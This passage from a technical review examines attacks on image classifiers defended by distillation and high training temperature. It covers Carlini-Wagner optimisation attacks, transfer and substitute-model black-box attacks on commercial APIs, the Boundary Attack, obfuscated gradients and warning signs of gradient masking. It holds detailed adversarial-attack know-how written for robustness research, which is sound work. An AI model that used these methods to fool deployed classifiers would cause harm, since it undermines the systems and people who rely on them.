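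Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on an undefended network, where it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. They concluded only that the distilled network was no more secure than the undefended one. The distilled network was easier to fool in this test, but they called it "not an entirely fair comparison" because they had tuned the attack to succeed against distilled networks.

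The warning is justified because the modified version seems to do worse on ordinary networks than the original JSMA-F, which reached 95.89% of its targets on the undefended MNIST network in 2015. The division by $T$ could explain this, though Carlini and Wagner do not state which value they used on the undefended network. If it was 100, the division would have made that network's small logits, and therefore its probabilities, almost equal. The derivative of the target's probability would then depend about equally on the slopes of all the other logits, which would bring back the flaw in JSMA-Z.

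A fairer comparison uses the better attack for each network. Those attacks succeeded 96.4% of the time against the distilled network and 95.89% against the undefended one, although the two figures come from different implementations. On this measure, distillation made no visible difference to how often an attacker could succeed by changing at most 112 pixels.

### An attack on the logit margin

JSMA never reverses a change, so even a repaired version may alter more pixels than necessary. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that instead search for the smallest successful change. The version for Euclidean distance minimises

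$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original. The second is a penalty equal to the largest other logit minus the target's logit. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting used here, the penalty falls to zero when the target's logit reaches the largest of the others, and after that only the distance matters. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the largest of the others by $\kappa$.

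Until the target's logit catches up with the leading logit, the gradient of the penalty is the slope of the leading logit minus the slope of the target's logit. The formula has no softmax, so nothing saturates. The other logits do not affect the gradient unless one of them takes the lead. In the four-class example, the penalty depends only on A and B, even if D is rising quickly, unless D takes the lead.

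Carlini and Wagner chose this penalty after comparing seven on undefended networks. One alternative had the same form but used probabilities instead of logits. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets and the same method of keeping pixels within range, the version with probabilities succeeded on 44% of images and the version with logits on 100%, so the softmax hindered the attack even without distillation.

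The constant $c$ sets the balance between distance and penalty, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that produces an adversarial example. This search also makes the attack independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by $k$ multiplies $f$ by $k$, and dividing $c$ by $k$ cancels the change, so the same image $x'$ minimises the objective with or without the scaling.

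The three-class example shows this in numbers. With B as the target, the ordinary network's penalty is $6 - 60h$ until it reaches zero at $h = 0.1$, so the attack minimises

$$h^2 + c\,\max(6 - 60h,\, 0)$$

If $c$ is 1/600, the minimum lies at $h = 0.05$, where the network still predicts A. Raising $c$ to 1/300 moves the minimum to $h = 0.1$, and raising it further has no effect. For the network distilled at $T = 100$, the penalty is $600 - 6{,}000h$, and the smallest $c$ that moves the minimum to $h = 0.1$ is 1/30,000, a hundredth of the earlier value.

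To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and optimise over $w$, which can take any value. They start from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store, and count an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fools the network.

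The other two distance measures do not suit gradient descent, so Carlini and Wagner adapted the method:

- For $L_0$, they run the $L_2$ attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and restore it permanently to its original value. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the attack no longer succeeds.
- For $L_\infty$, they penalise every change larger than a threshold $\tau$. If the attack keeps all changes below the threshold, they lower it by a tenth and try again.

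### What the new attacks found

Carlini and Wagner retrained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the 2015 paper with distillation at $T = 100$. Their attacks succeeded on every image under all three distance measures, while all earlier attacks failed. The table shows the average size of the change to the image when they picked the target class at random.

| Distance and dataset | Undefended | Distilled at $T = 100$ | Increase |
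|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels), MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| $L_0$ (pixels), CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| $L_2$, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| $L_2$, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| $L_\infty$, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| $L_\infty$, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

These measurements also show how far JSMA was from optimal in 2015. With the easiest of the nine targets for each MNIST image, Papernot and colleagues had measured a rise from about 12 pixels to 108. Carlini and Wagner needed 8.5 pixels on the undefended network and 10 on the distilled one, an increase of 18%. JSMA was therefore fairly close to the better attack on the undefended network but changed about eleven times as many pixels on the distilled one. (The 2015 network trained at $T = 20$, not 100, but this matters little if temperature does not affect robustness.)

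Carlini and Wagner tested that by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. The average distance their $L_2$ attack needed did not change with temperature (the correlation was −0.05). A higher temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

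Still, the distilled networks in the table needed larger changes than the undefended ones. Carlini and Wagner called the benefit marginal, which is fair for MNIST but understates the result for CIFAR-10. There the average $L_2$ distance rose by 82% for a random target and more than doubled for the easiest target, from 0.17 to 0.36. They also wrote that their $L_\infty$ attack performed about equally well on distilled and undefended networks, although the average change it needed on CIFAR-10 rose by 77%.

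The changes remained tiny in absolute terms. An $L_2$ distance of 0.60, spread over the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, is a typical change of less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 per feature, compared with about 1.5 for the undefended network. The defence had at best moved the boundary slightly further from the images.

The cause of the remaining effect is unclear. It can't be the scaling of the logits, because the attack adjusts $c$ to compensate. Training on soft labels might have moved the class boundaries, but the temperature results on MNIST count against this. Labels become softer as the temperature rises, so if soft labels had pushed the boundaries outwards, the distance should have risen with temperature too. The 25% increase on MNIST may be due more to ordinary variation between training runs.

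For CIFAR-10, soft labels are a more plausible explanation. Carlini and Wagner noted that their undefended network overfitted heavily, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones. Papernot and colleagues had expected soft labels to reduce this kind of overfitting. But Carlini and Wagner published the temperature experiment only for MNIST, so for CIFAR-10 their results can't separate the effect of the labels from chance. All the distances are also upper bounds, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

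### The unexplained failure of FGSM

Dividing the logits by $T$ repaired L-BFGS and JSMA, so it should also have repaired FGSM. Carlini and Wagner tried it, found that distillation still stopped the attack, and said they could not explain why. They gave no success rate and cited the July 2016 note by Papernot and McDaniel, which reports that FGSM fails on distilled networks but does not mention dividing the logits.

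Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain why FGSM still works less well on the distilled network after its logits are divided by 100. The division makes the logits slightly smaller on average than the ordinary network's. The softmax's derivatives would then underflow only for images whose logit margin was more than about 8,800 before the division. If distillation had only multiplied the logits by 100, dividing them would have recovered the ordinary network, and FGSM would have worked equally well on both.

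This also rules out explanations based on the size of the gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that FGSM failed when applied directly to networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, and suggests that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images. Katzir and Elovici objected that distillation shrinks them for every correctly classified image, whether or not the network trained on it. Either account explains why unmodified FGSM fails, but not a failure after the division, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

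The attack may have been weak even without distillation. Carlini and Wagner used the targeted form of FGSM. On undefended networks, it reached a randomly chosen target for only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, even though they searched for the best step size for each image. For the hardest target, the rates were 0% and 1%. Without a success rate for the distilled network, we cannot tell how much of the failure was due to distillation.

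The length of the step could also matter. Lee and Chandrakasan showed that the gradient at the original image can be misleading for a single large step. If distillation makes the direction of the gradient change more quickly, FGSM would miss adversarial examples that an attack with smaller steps would find. The PGD attacks run by Pintor and colleagues and in the SecML-Torch tutorial fit this idea, since both succeeded with many small steps once they took the gradient from the logits. But neither test included a single large step, so the results do not isolate the effect of step size.

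Experiments with one large step support a different answer. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested networks distilled at $T = 50$ on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces. Untargeted FGSM usually left the MNIST and notMNIST images unchanged because the gradient had underflowed. When they used targeted FGSM, aiming at the next class in order, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks became as vulnerable as the others. Katzir and Elovici got the same result in their two-digit experiment.

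Both groups made targeted FGSM work on distilled networks without dividing the logits by $T$. It is therefore doubtful that distillation has some further property that protects against single-step attacks, and more likely that the 2016 result came from a weak attack or an implementation detail. Neither experiment settles this, because neither repeated the test with the divided logits. A direct test would run the same single-step attack on a distilled and an undefended network, with the same targets and step size, and compare its success with and without the division.

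## How to tell masking from robustness

When a gradient-based attack fails, either the model has no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size or the attack missed it. The repaired attacks settled this for distilled networks, but each repair required working out what had gone wrong inside the network. A quicker check is to search with a method that never computes the defended model's gradients. If that method finds an adversarial example at a perturbation size where the gradient-based attack found none, the model is masking its gradients. If it finds none, the model may still be masking them, because both searches may have missed the same examples.

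### Transfer from an undefended model

Carlini and Wagner crafted adversarial examples on an ordinary network, whose gradients were intact, and tested them on a distilled one. They argued that any defence that makes a network robust must stop such examples from transferring. Otherwise an attacker can craft them on an undefended network and use them against the defended one.

An adversarial example that barely crosses the first network's class boundary may not cross the second network's, which lies in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner therefore raised the confidence parameter $\kappa$, which sets by how much the target class's logit must exceed all the others.

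In the three-class example, the attack with $\kappa = 0$ stops at $h = 0.1$, where A and B tie. With $\kappa = 5$ it continues to $h = 0.2$, where the logits are −2, 4 and −1. A second network that switches from A to B at $h = 0.13$ would assign the image at $h = 0.1$ to A and the image at $h = 0.2$ to B.

As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred between them rose linearly with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When they repeated the experiment with a second network distilled at $T = 100$, transfer again reached 100%, but only at $\kappa = 40$.

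The distilled network's larger logits cannot explain the higher threshold, because $\kappa$ measures the logit lead on the ordinary network. More likely, the distilled network's boundary lies a little further from the inputs or matches the ordinary network's boundary less closely. A more distant boundary would fit the slightly larger changes that direct attacks needed on distilled MNIST networks.

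A high $\kappa$ requires the attack to change the image more. A lead of 20 is already large for an ordinary MNIST network, because the absolute values of the logits must add up to at least 20, and Carlini and Wagner had measured an average sum of 5.8. They plotted transfer against $\kappa$ rather than distance, so the experiment proves that adversarial examples still exist after distillation, but not how close they are to the original images. Anyone who uses this test to detect masking should also record the size of the changes that transferred.

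A failure to transfer says much less than a success. At low $\kappa$, many examples failed to transfer even between the two undefended networks.

### Substitutes trained on the model's answers

An attacker who has no suitable ordinary network can train one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no large labelled dataset and sees only the class that the target model predicts. The attacker starts with a few images, such as ten of each digit, uses the target model to label them, and trains a substitute on those labels.

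A hundred images are too few to reproduce the target's boundaries, so the attacker has to invent more. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but substitutes trained that way did not learn, probably because noise doesn't resemble real inputs. They had more success moving each existing image in the direction in which the substitute's output changes:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F(x)_y\big)$$

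Here $F$ is the substitute, $y$ is the class the target model gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The attacker uses the target model to label the new images, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on models hosted by three companies. A network at MetaMind, an online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the examples crafted on the substitute. For Amazon and Google, they used logistic regression, a far simpler model than a deep network, as the substitute. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

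These experiments tested whether the method works against a remote system, not whether a particular defence withstands it. But the method suits a distilled network well, because temperature does not affect the predicted class. A saturated network gives the attacker the same labels as it would at its training temperature.

### The Boundary Attack

Transfer works only if two networks have similar boundaries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this dependence with the Boundary Attack, the gradient-free method that Boenisch and colleagues later used on privately trained networks. It runs on the defended model itself and uses only the predicted class:

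1. Start from an image that is already adversarial. For an untargeted attack, this can be an image of random pixel values. For a targeted one, it is any image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the result is still adversarial, take a small step towards the original, and keep it if the image remains adversarial.
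4. Repeat until no further progress towards the original is possible.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. A small enough piece of the boundary is almost flat, so about half of the sideways steps should land on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

On undefended networks, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. Brendel and colleagues scored each attack by squaring the $L_2$ distance, dividing by the number of input values, and taking the median over the test images. On CIFAR-10 the Boundary Attack scored $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$, DeepFool $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ and the Carlini-Wagner attack $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$. On MNIST the Boundary Attack did worse than the Carlini-Wagner attack, scoring 0.0036 against 0.0022.

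They then trained distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's code and gave the attack nothing but the predicted class.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 | fails | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Brendel and colleagues describe the changes on distilled and ordinary networks as fairly similar in size. This is accurate for MNIST, where converting the scores to distances on the 0-to-1 brightness scale gives about 1.7 for the ordinary network and 1.8 for the distilled one, an increase of 8%. But on CIFAR-10 the distance rose by 52%, from about 0.13 to 0.20.

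Carlini and Wagner had found the same pattern, with a modest increase on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. Masked gradients cannot hinder an attack that uses no gradients, so they probably did not cause the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, where distillation may really have moved the boundary. Even so, 0.20 is a typical change of less than one brightness level out of 255 per feature.

The attack is slow. On ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. The attack needs considerably fewer predictions if the attacker only wants a change too small to notice, rather than the smallest possible one. A defender testing a model also has no query limit.

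### Attackers who see only probabilities

Attacks through the logits could be called unrealistic, because an online service shows its users probabilities at most. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) considered this restricted access in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* and argued that distilled networks resisted every published attack under it.

In exact arithmetic, hiding the logits would achieve nothing. The softmax divides every class by the same sum, which cancels when one takes logarithms and subtracts:

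$$\log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_j = Z(x)_i - Z(x)_j$$

An attacker can compute the logit margin from the probabilities alone. On a distilled network, however, most of the probabilities underflow to zero, so the attack starts with an infinite loss. Liu and colleagues added a small constant to each probability, which keeps the loss finite but leaves it flat.

To fix this, they added random noise to the image at every step of the optimisation. On a network distilled at $T = 5$, the attack reached its target in about 20% of attempts without noise and in over 85% with noise of standard deviation 0.4.

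Adding noise to the image sometimes restores the gradient, probably because it moves the image to a point with a smaller logit margin, where the target's probability is large enough to store. Liu and colleagues instead compare the class boundary after distillation to an "iron wall" and suggest that noise moves the image to a place from which it can get around the wall. Their explanation is less plausible because scaling the logits does not make a boundary harder to cross.

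The attack worked less well at higher temperatures, so the researchers also crafted examples on one distilled network and tested them on another. The table shows the percentage of these examples that the second network assigned to the target class.

| Crafted on a network with | Tested at $T = 5$ | Tested at $T = 20$ | Tested at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 5$ | 86.6 | 84.4 | 78.8 |
| $T = 10$ | 64.4 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
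| $T = 20$ | 46.6 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
| $T = 70$ | 37.7 | 37.7 | 35.5 |
| $T = 100$ | 26.6 | 24.4 | 26.6 |

Attack success depends heavily on the temperature of the network used to craft the examples, and hardly at all on the temperature of the network under attack. Examples crafted on the $T = 5$ network fooled the $T = 100$ network three times as often as examples crafted on the $T = 100$ network itself. We would expect this if a higher temperature makes adversarial examples harder to find but leaves them in place.

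The exact figures deserve some caution because Liu and colleagues report about 35% for the direct attack at $T = 100$ in their text but 26.6% in their table. Every entry in the table is also a multiple of 1/90, which suggests 90 attempts per entry, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues call the use of a low-temperature network a bypass attack. They concede that it is not strictly black-box, because the attacker needs access to such a network, but suggest that a company might have released one earlier. An attacker could also train an ordinary network or a substitute and craft high-confidence examples on that. The direct attack may not be black-box either, since it relies on Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how someone who sees only probabilities would compute the gradient.

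Restricting the model outputs users see can make an attack take more time or more queries, but it doesn't move the class boundary. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class, not the probabilities.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, researchers routinely tested their defences with iterative attacks, and new defences had appeared that seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of these, not including defensive distillation, from papers accepted that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The researchers who proposed the nine defences claimed they were robust against white-box attackers, but gave no mathematical proof.

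Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues define as gradient masking that follows necessarily from the way someone designed the defence. They contrast it with masking that a network learns during training. They distinguish three types and give an attack for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative or causes numerical errors. The attacker runs the model unchanged to get its prediction, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation.
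- Stochastic gradients arise when the defence randomly alters the image or the network on every run. A gradient from one run describes only one random version of the model, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, for example when a defence repeatedly processes the image before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the image as a function of other variables, chosen so that the processing leaves it unchanged, and optimises those variables.

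Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish, but it is closest to the shattered-gradient type of masking because its zero gradients come from rounding rather than from the length of the computation. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack divides the logits by $T$ only when computing derivatives, which also resembles the attack on shattered gradients.

For some of these defences, the table compares accuracy under attack in the designers' own tests with accuracy under the new attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples.

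| Defence | Type of gradient | Accuracy measured by the designers (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50 | 0 |
| The same encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 80 | 30 |
| Transforming the image before classifying it (ImageNet) | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60 | 0 |
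| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8 | 0 |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46 | 9 |

Athalye and colleagues completely circumvented six of the seven defences and partly circumvented the seventh, with a 45% success rate. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every pixel could change by up to 0.031, and the new attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

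Adding the pixel encoding to this stronger defence lowered its accuracy from 47% to 30%. Adversarial training works only as well as the attack that generates its examples, and the encoding had forced its designers to use a weak one. Masking made a partly robust network less robust, while the accuracy its designers measured went up.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing because of the gradients. Each result comes from comparing two attacks, or one attack under two limits, and should not occur if the stronger search is working properly.

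| Warning sign | Why it suggests masking | Does a distilled network show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative attack | Small steps can reach any point that one large step can, so the iterative attack must have got stuck | Not expected, since a zero gradient stops both |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can run every black-box attack too | Yes, transfer and the Boundary Attack succeed where FGSM fails |
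| An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker is free to replace the whole image with one from another class | Yes, the older attacks failed even when Carlini and Wagner accepted a change of any size |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed | Random changes rarely fool a network, so a working attack should have found an example first | Uncertain |
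| A higher size limit does not increase success | Every change allowed under the lower limit is still allowed | Yes, a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged whatever the limit |

The original results for the pixel encoding included one of these signs. Examples transferred from another network reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

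For distillation, the easiest check would have been to remove the limit on how much an attack could change the image. In the 2015 and 2016 tests, an attack could have failed because adversarial examples required larger changes than the limits allowed. If an attack still fails when it can overwrite every pixel, that explanation is ruled out.

It is harder to predict whether random sampling would have exposed the masking. Random noise of 0.3 fooled the small MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues on 5% of images, while an FGSM step of 0.3 fooled a network distilled at $T = 100$ on under 1.5%. These were different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but sampling many random changes per image might have worked. With a much smaller limit on the size of the changes, it probably would not have, because random noise that small hardly ever fools even an undefended network.

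### Why a clean result proves little

A network can pass these checks without being robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with gradient clipping, which caps the gradients used to update the weights. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, the network's accuracy was 54% under the one-step attack FGSM, 41% under the black-box attack SPSA, and 11.5% under the iterative attack PGD. PGD was therefore stronger than the other two, as it should be. Doubling the limit lowered all three figures, and PGD without a limit reduced accuracy to zero.

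Gomes did not report a test with random sampling, but the network showed none of the other four warning signs. AutoAttack, a suite of attacks by Croce and Hein, then reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at the original limit of 8/255. An evaluator who relied on the warning signs would have accepted 11.5% as the real accuracy under attack.

The signs can show only that one attack is weaker than it should be relative to another, so they can't detect masking if every attack in the comparison is weak. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover all cases of masking. They also note that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

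Small samples can also produce false alarms. On one adversarially trained network, accuracy was 36% under SPSA and 38% under PGD, so the black-box attack nominally did better. Gomes's SPSA results are all whole percentages and the PGD results are multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of 100 and 200 images. With samples that small, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A certified lower bound avoids the asymmetry because it comes from a proof rather than a search. The bound $\Delta_{adv}(x) \geq m(x)/L$ becomes a certificate if someone can prove the value of $L$, the fastest rate at which the logit margin $m(x)$ can fall near $x$. Masking cannot inflate the certified distance. If a certificate rules out changes smaller than 0.05 and an attack succeeds with 0.06, the smallest successful change lies between the two. However, provable values of $L$ for deep networks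 tend to be much too large, so the guaranteed distance is much too small.

### Measuring masking by degree

Gomes objected that the warning signs give yes-or-no answers and that some of them take a lot of computing. He proposed five numerical measures that would allow researchers to compare models, and tried them on 25 CIFAR-10 models. Two of them worked best:

- FGSM-PGD cosine similarity compares the direction of a single FGSM step with the direction of the change that PGD finds in ten steps. It is 1 if the directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles.
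- PGD collinearity compares the change after each PGD step with the change after the next one, using the same cosine, and averages the results.

A low value on either measure means the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the loss is highest. The table gives the cosine similarity of some of the models and their accuracy with changes of up to 8/255.

| Model | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Cosine similarity |
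|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |

Two published defences, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering, would have ranked among the most robust models in the study if they had been tested only with PGD, but AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 39%. Their cosine similarities were lower than those of the other nine published defences, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. For these eleven models, cosine similarity therefore separated the two that masked their gradients from the rest.

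The similarity score worked less well across the whole set. The undefended ResNet-18 scored as low as the worst masked model. A low score therefore cannot distinguish a defence that hides adversarial examples from an undefended network whose gradients are a poor guide over long distances. Gomes suggests comparing each model with a robust one of the same architecture, but both the undefended and the masked network would score far below the robust one.

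The validation was also partly circular, because Gomes judged the measures by how well they tracked the difference in accuracy between FGSM and stronger attacks, including PGD, and the cosine similarity measure itself compares FGSM with PGD. The paper is a preprint that still contains drafting notes, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

Gomes did not test a distilled network, and the measures' definitions suggest they would work badly on one. If the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM returns a change of zero, which has no direction, so the cosine is undefined. Another measure is the average size of the gradient. Gomes expected masking to increase it, but distillation shrinks it for most images.

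Another measure, linearisation error, is the difference between the predicted class's logit at a nearby point and a straight-line estimate of it, divided by the logit's actual value. Multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies the difference by 100, so the result stays the same. Counting the images whose computed gradient is zero would be more informative for this kind of masking.

### Standard suites and adaptive attacks

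AutoAttack is now a common starting point for evaluating a defence, and Gomes treated its result as the closest available approximation to true robustness. To build it, Croce and Hein combined two versions of AutoPGD with an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary and a black-box attack based on random search. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

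One version of AutoPGD uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by the scale of the logits. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, the loss for class $y$ is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the fraction's numerator and denominator equally, which leaves its value unchanged. In the three-class example, the loss for A is $-6/7$ in both the ordinary network and the network distilled at $T = 100$. Its derivative with respect to the feature is also about 3.7 in both, so saturation has no effect on the attack.

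Attacks that use cross-entropy still suffer from the rounding errors that Yu described in 2025.

A fixed suite of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, so Athalye and colleagues consider an adaptive attack necessary for any proposed defence. The attack has to be designed after the defence is final, using full knowledge of how the defence works. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, much as a model needs fresh test data after its developers have tuned it on the old data.

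They also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every image reduces it to zero.

An evaluation also should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time. Two defences are equally robust if their adversarial examples are equally close, even if finding one takes a second on the first defence and ten seconds on the second. The designers of random resizing and padding considered an attack that covered the full range of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged gradients over random samples, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

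## Later defences built on distillation and temperature

After the attacks of 2016, researchers kept building defences on distillation and temperature. Some used soft labels, some used high training temperatures, and some combined one of these with adversarial training. Each approach could make a network more robust, but a high training temperature can also make a network look robust in tests by masking its gradients.

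### The 2017 revision of defensive distillation

Papernot and McDaniel conceded that attackers could evade the original defensive distillation method by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network or by using optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's.

Their revision still trains two networks in turn, but both keep a temperature of 1 throughout. The second network also has an extra outlier class for inputs that don't resemble the training data. Its training labels depend on how uncertain the first network is about each image, which Papernot and McDaniel measured with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Dropout normally runs only during training. They left it on afterwards, passed each image through the first network $N = 20$ times, and computed how much the logits varied:

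$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\big(z_j^m(x) - \bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

Here $z_j^m$ is the logit of class $j$ on pass $m$ and $\bar z_j$ is its average over the passes. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest value over the training data, the label for an image is

$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}$$

and zero for every other class. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.9$, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. Unlike the soft labels of 2015, these labels contain no information about which digits resemble each other. The first network contributes a single number per image.

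Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the training loss to protect against very small changes:

$$-\gamma \max\Big(\max_{j \neq \text{correct, outlier}} z_j - z_{\text{correct}},\; \kappa\Big)$$

They set $\kappa = 40$. As printed, the term is constant unless a wrong class leads by more than 40, so it would almost never affect training. They probably meant to add $\gamma\max(\ldots, -\kappa)$, which resembles the penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack. That term would lower the loss as the correct class's lead over the other digits grows, up to a lead of 40.

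They tested the defence on MNIST with the fast gradient method (FGM), of which FGSM is one form, JSMA, and AdaDelta, an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's and named after its optimiser. They counted an attack as failed if the network recovered the correct digit or chose the outlier class. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% of the FGM examples, 92.2% of the JSMA examples and 96.0% of the AdaDelta examples. The defended network handled a large share of the FGM and JSMA examples correctly when the $L_2$ change was below 4, but AdaDelta still succeeded at some confidence settings. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the defended network rejected fewer than 1% of them as outliers.

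To check for masking, Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. These examples fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did. The original version of defensive distillation had failed this kind of test.

The FGM result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. If the network fits its labels, nearly all the probability outside the correct class belongs to the outlier class. A step that increases the loss for the correct class then pushes the image mainly towards the outlier class, where the defender counts it as detected. Papernot and McDaniel restricted JSMA and AdaDelta to targeting real digits, but they don't describe a similar change to FGM. Adversarial examples made on undefended networks avoid this problem, so the transfer results are more convincing.

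The revision uses neither a high temperature nor adversarial training, so any gain must come from the outlier class, the uncertainty labels or the extra loss term. Papernot and McDaniel varied $\alpha$ and the number of dropout passes but did not test these three components separately. They called the evaluation preliminary. It covers one easy dataset, and they ran the two slower attacks on fewer images.

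### A defence designed to mask gradients

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, took the opposite approach and tried to make the gradients zero. Building on Katzir and Elovici's observation that distillation leaves the targeted gradient intact, they inserted a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) between the logits and the softmax to remove that gradient as well. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1.

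During training, the network computes $\tanh(z_k/T)$ for each logit, with $T = 20$ on MNIST and $T = 50$ on CIFAR-10. Afterwards, the defender sets $T$ to 1, as in defensive distillation. The derivative of the loss for label $y$ with respect to a logit is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial z_k} = (p_k - \delta_{ky})\,\big(1 - \tanh^2 z_k\big)$$

A targeted attack on a distilled network exploits the first factor, which the second now cancels. Suppose a logit divided by 20 equals 2 during training, so that the second factor is 0.07. With the temperature removed, the logit is 40 and the factor is about $7 \times 10^{-35}$. A computer that calculates it as $1 - \tanh^2 z$ gets exactly zero, even in 64-bit arithmetic, because $\tanh 40$ rounds to 1.

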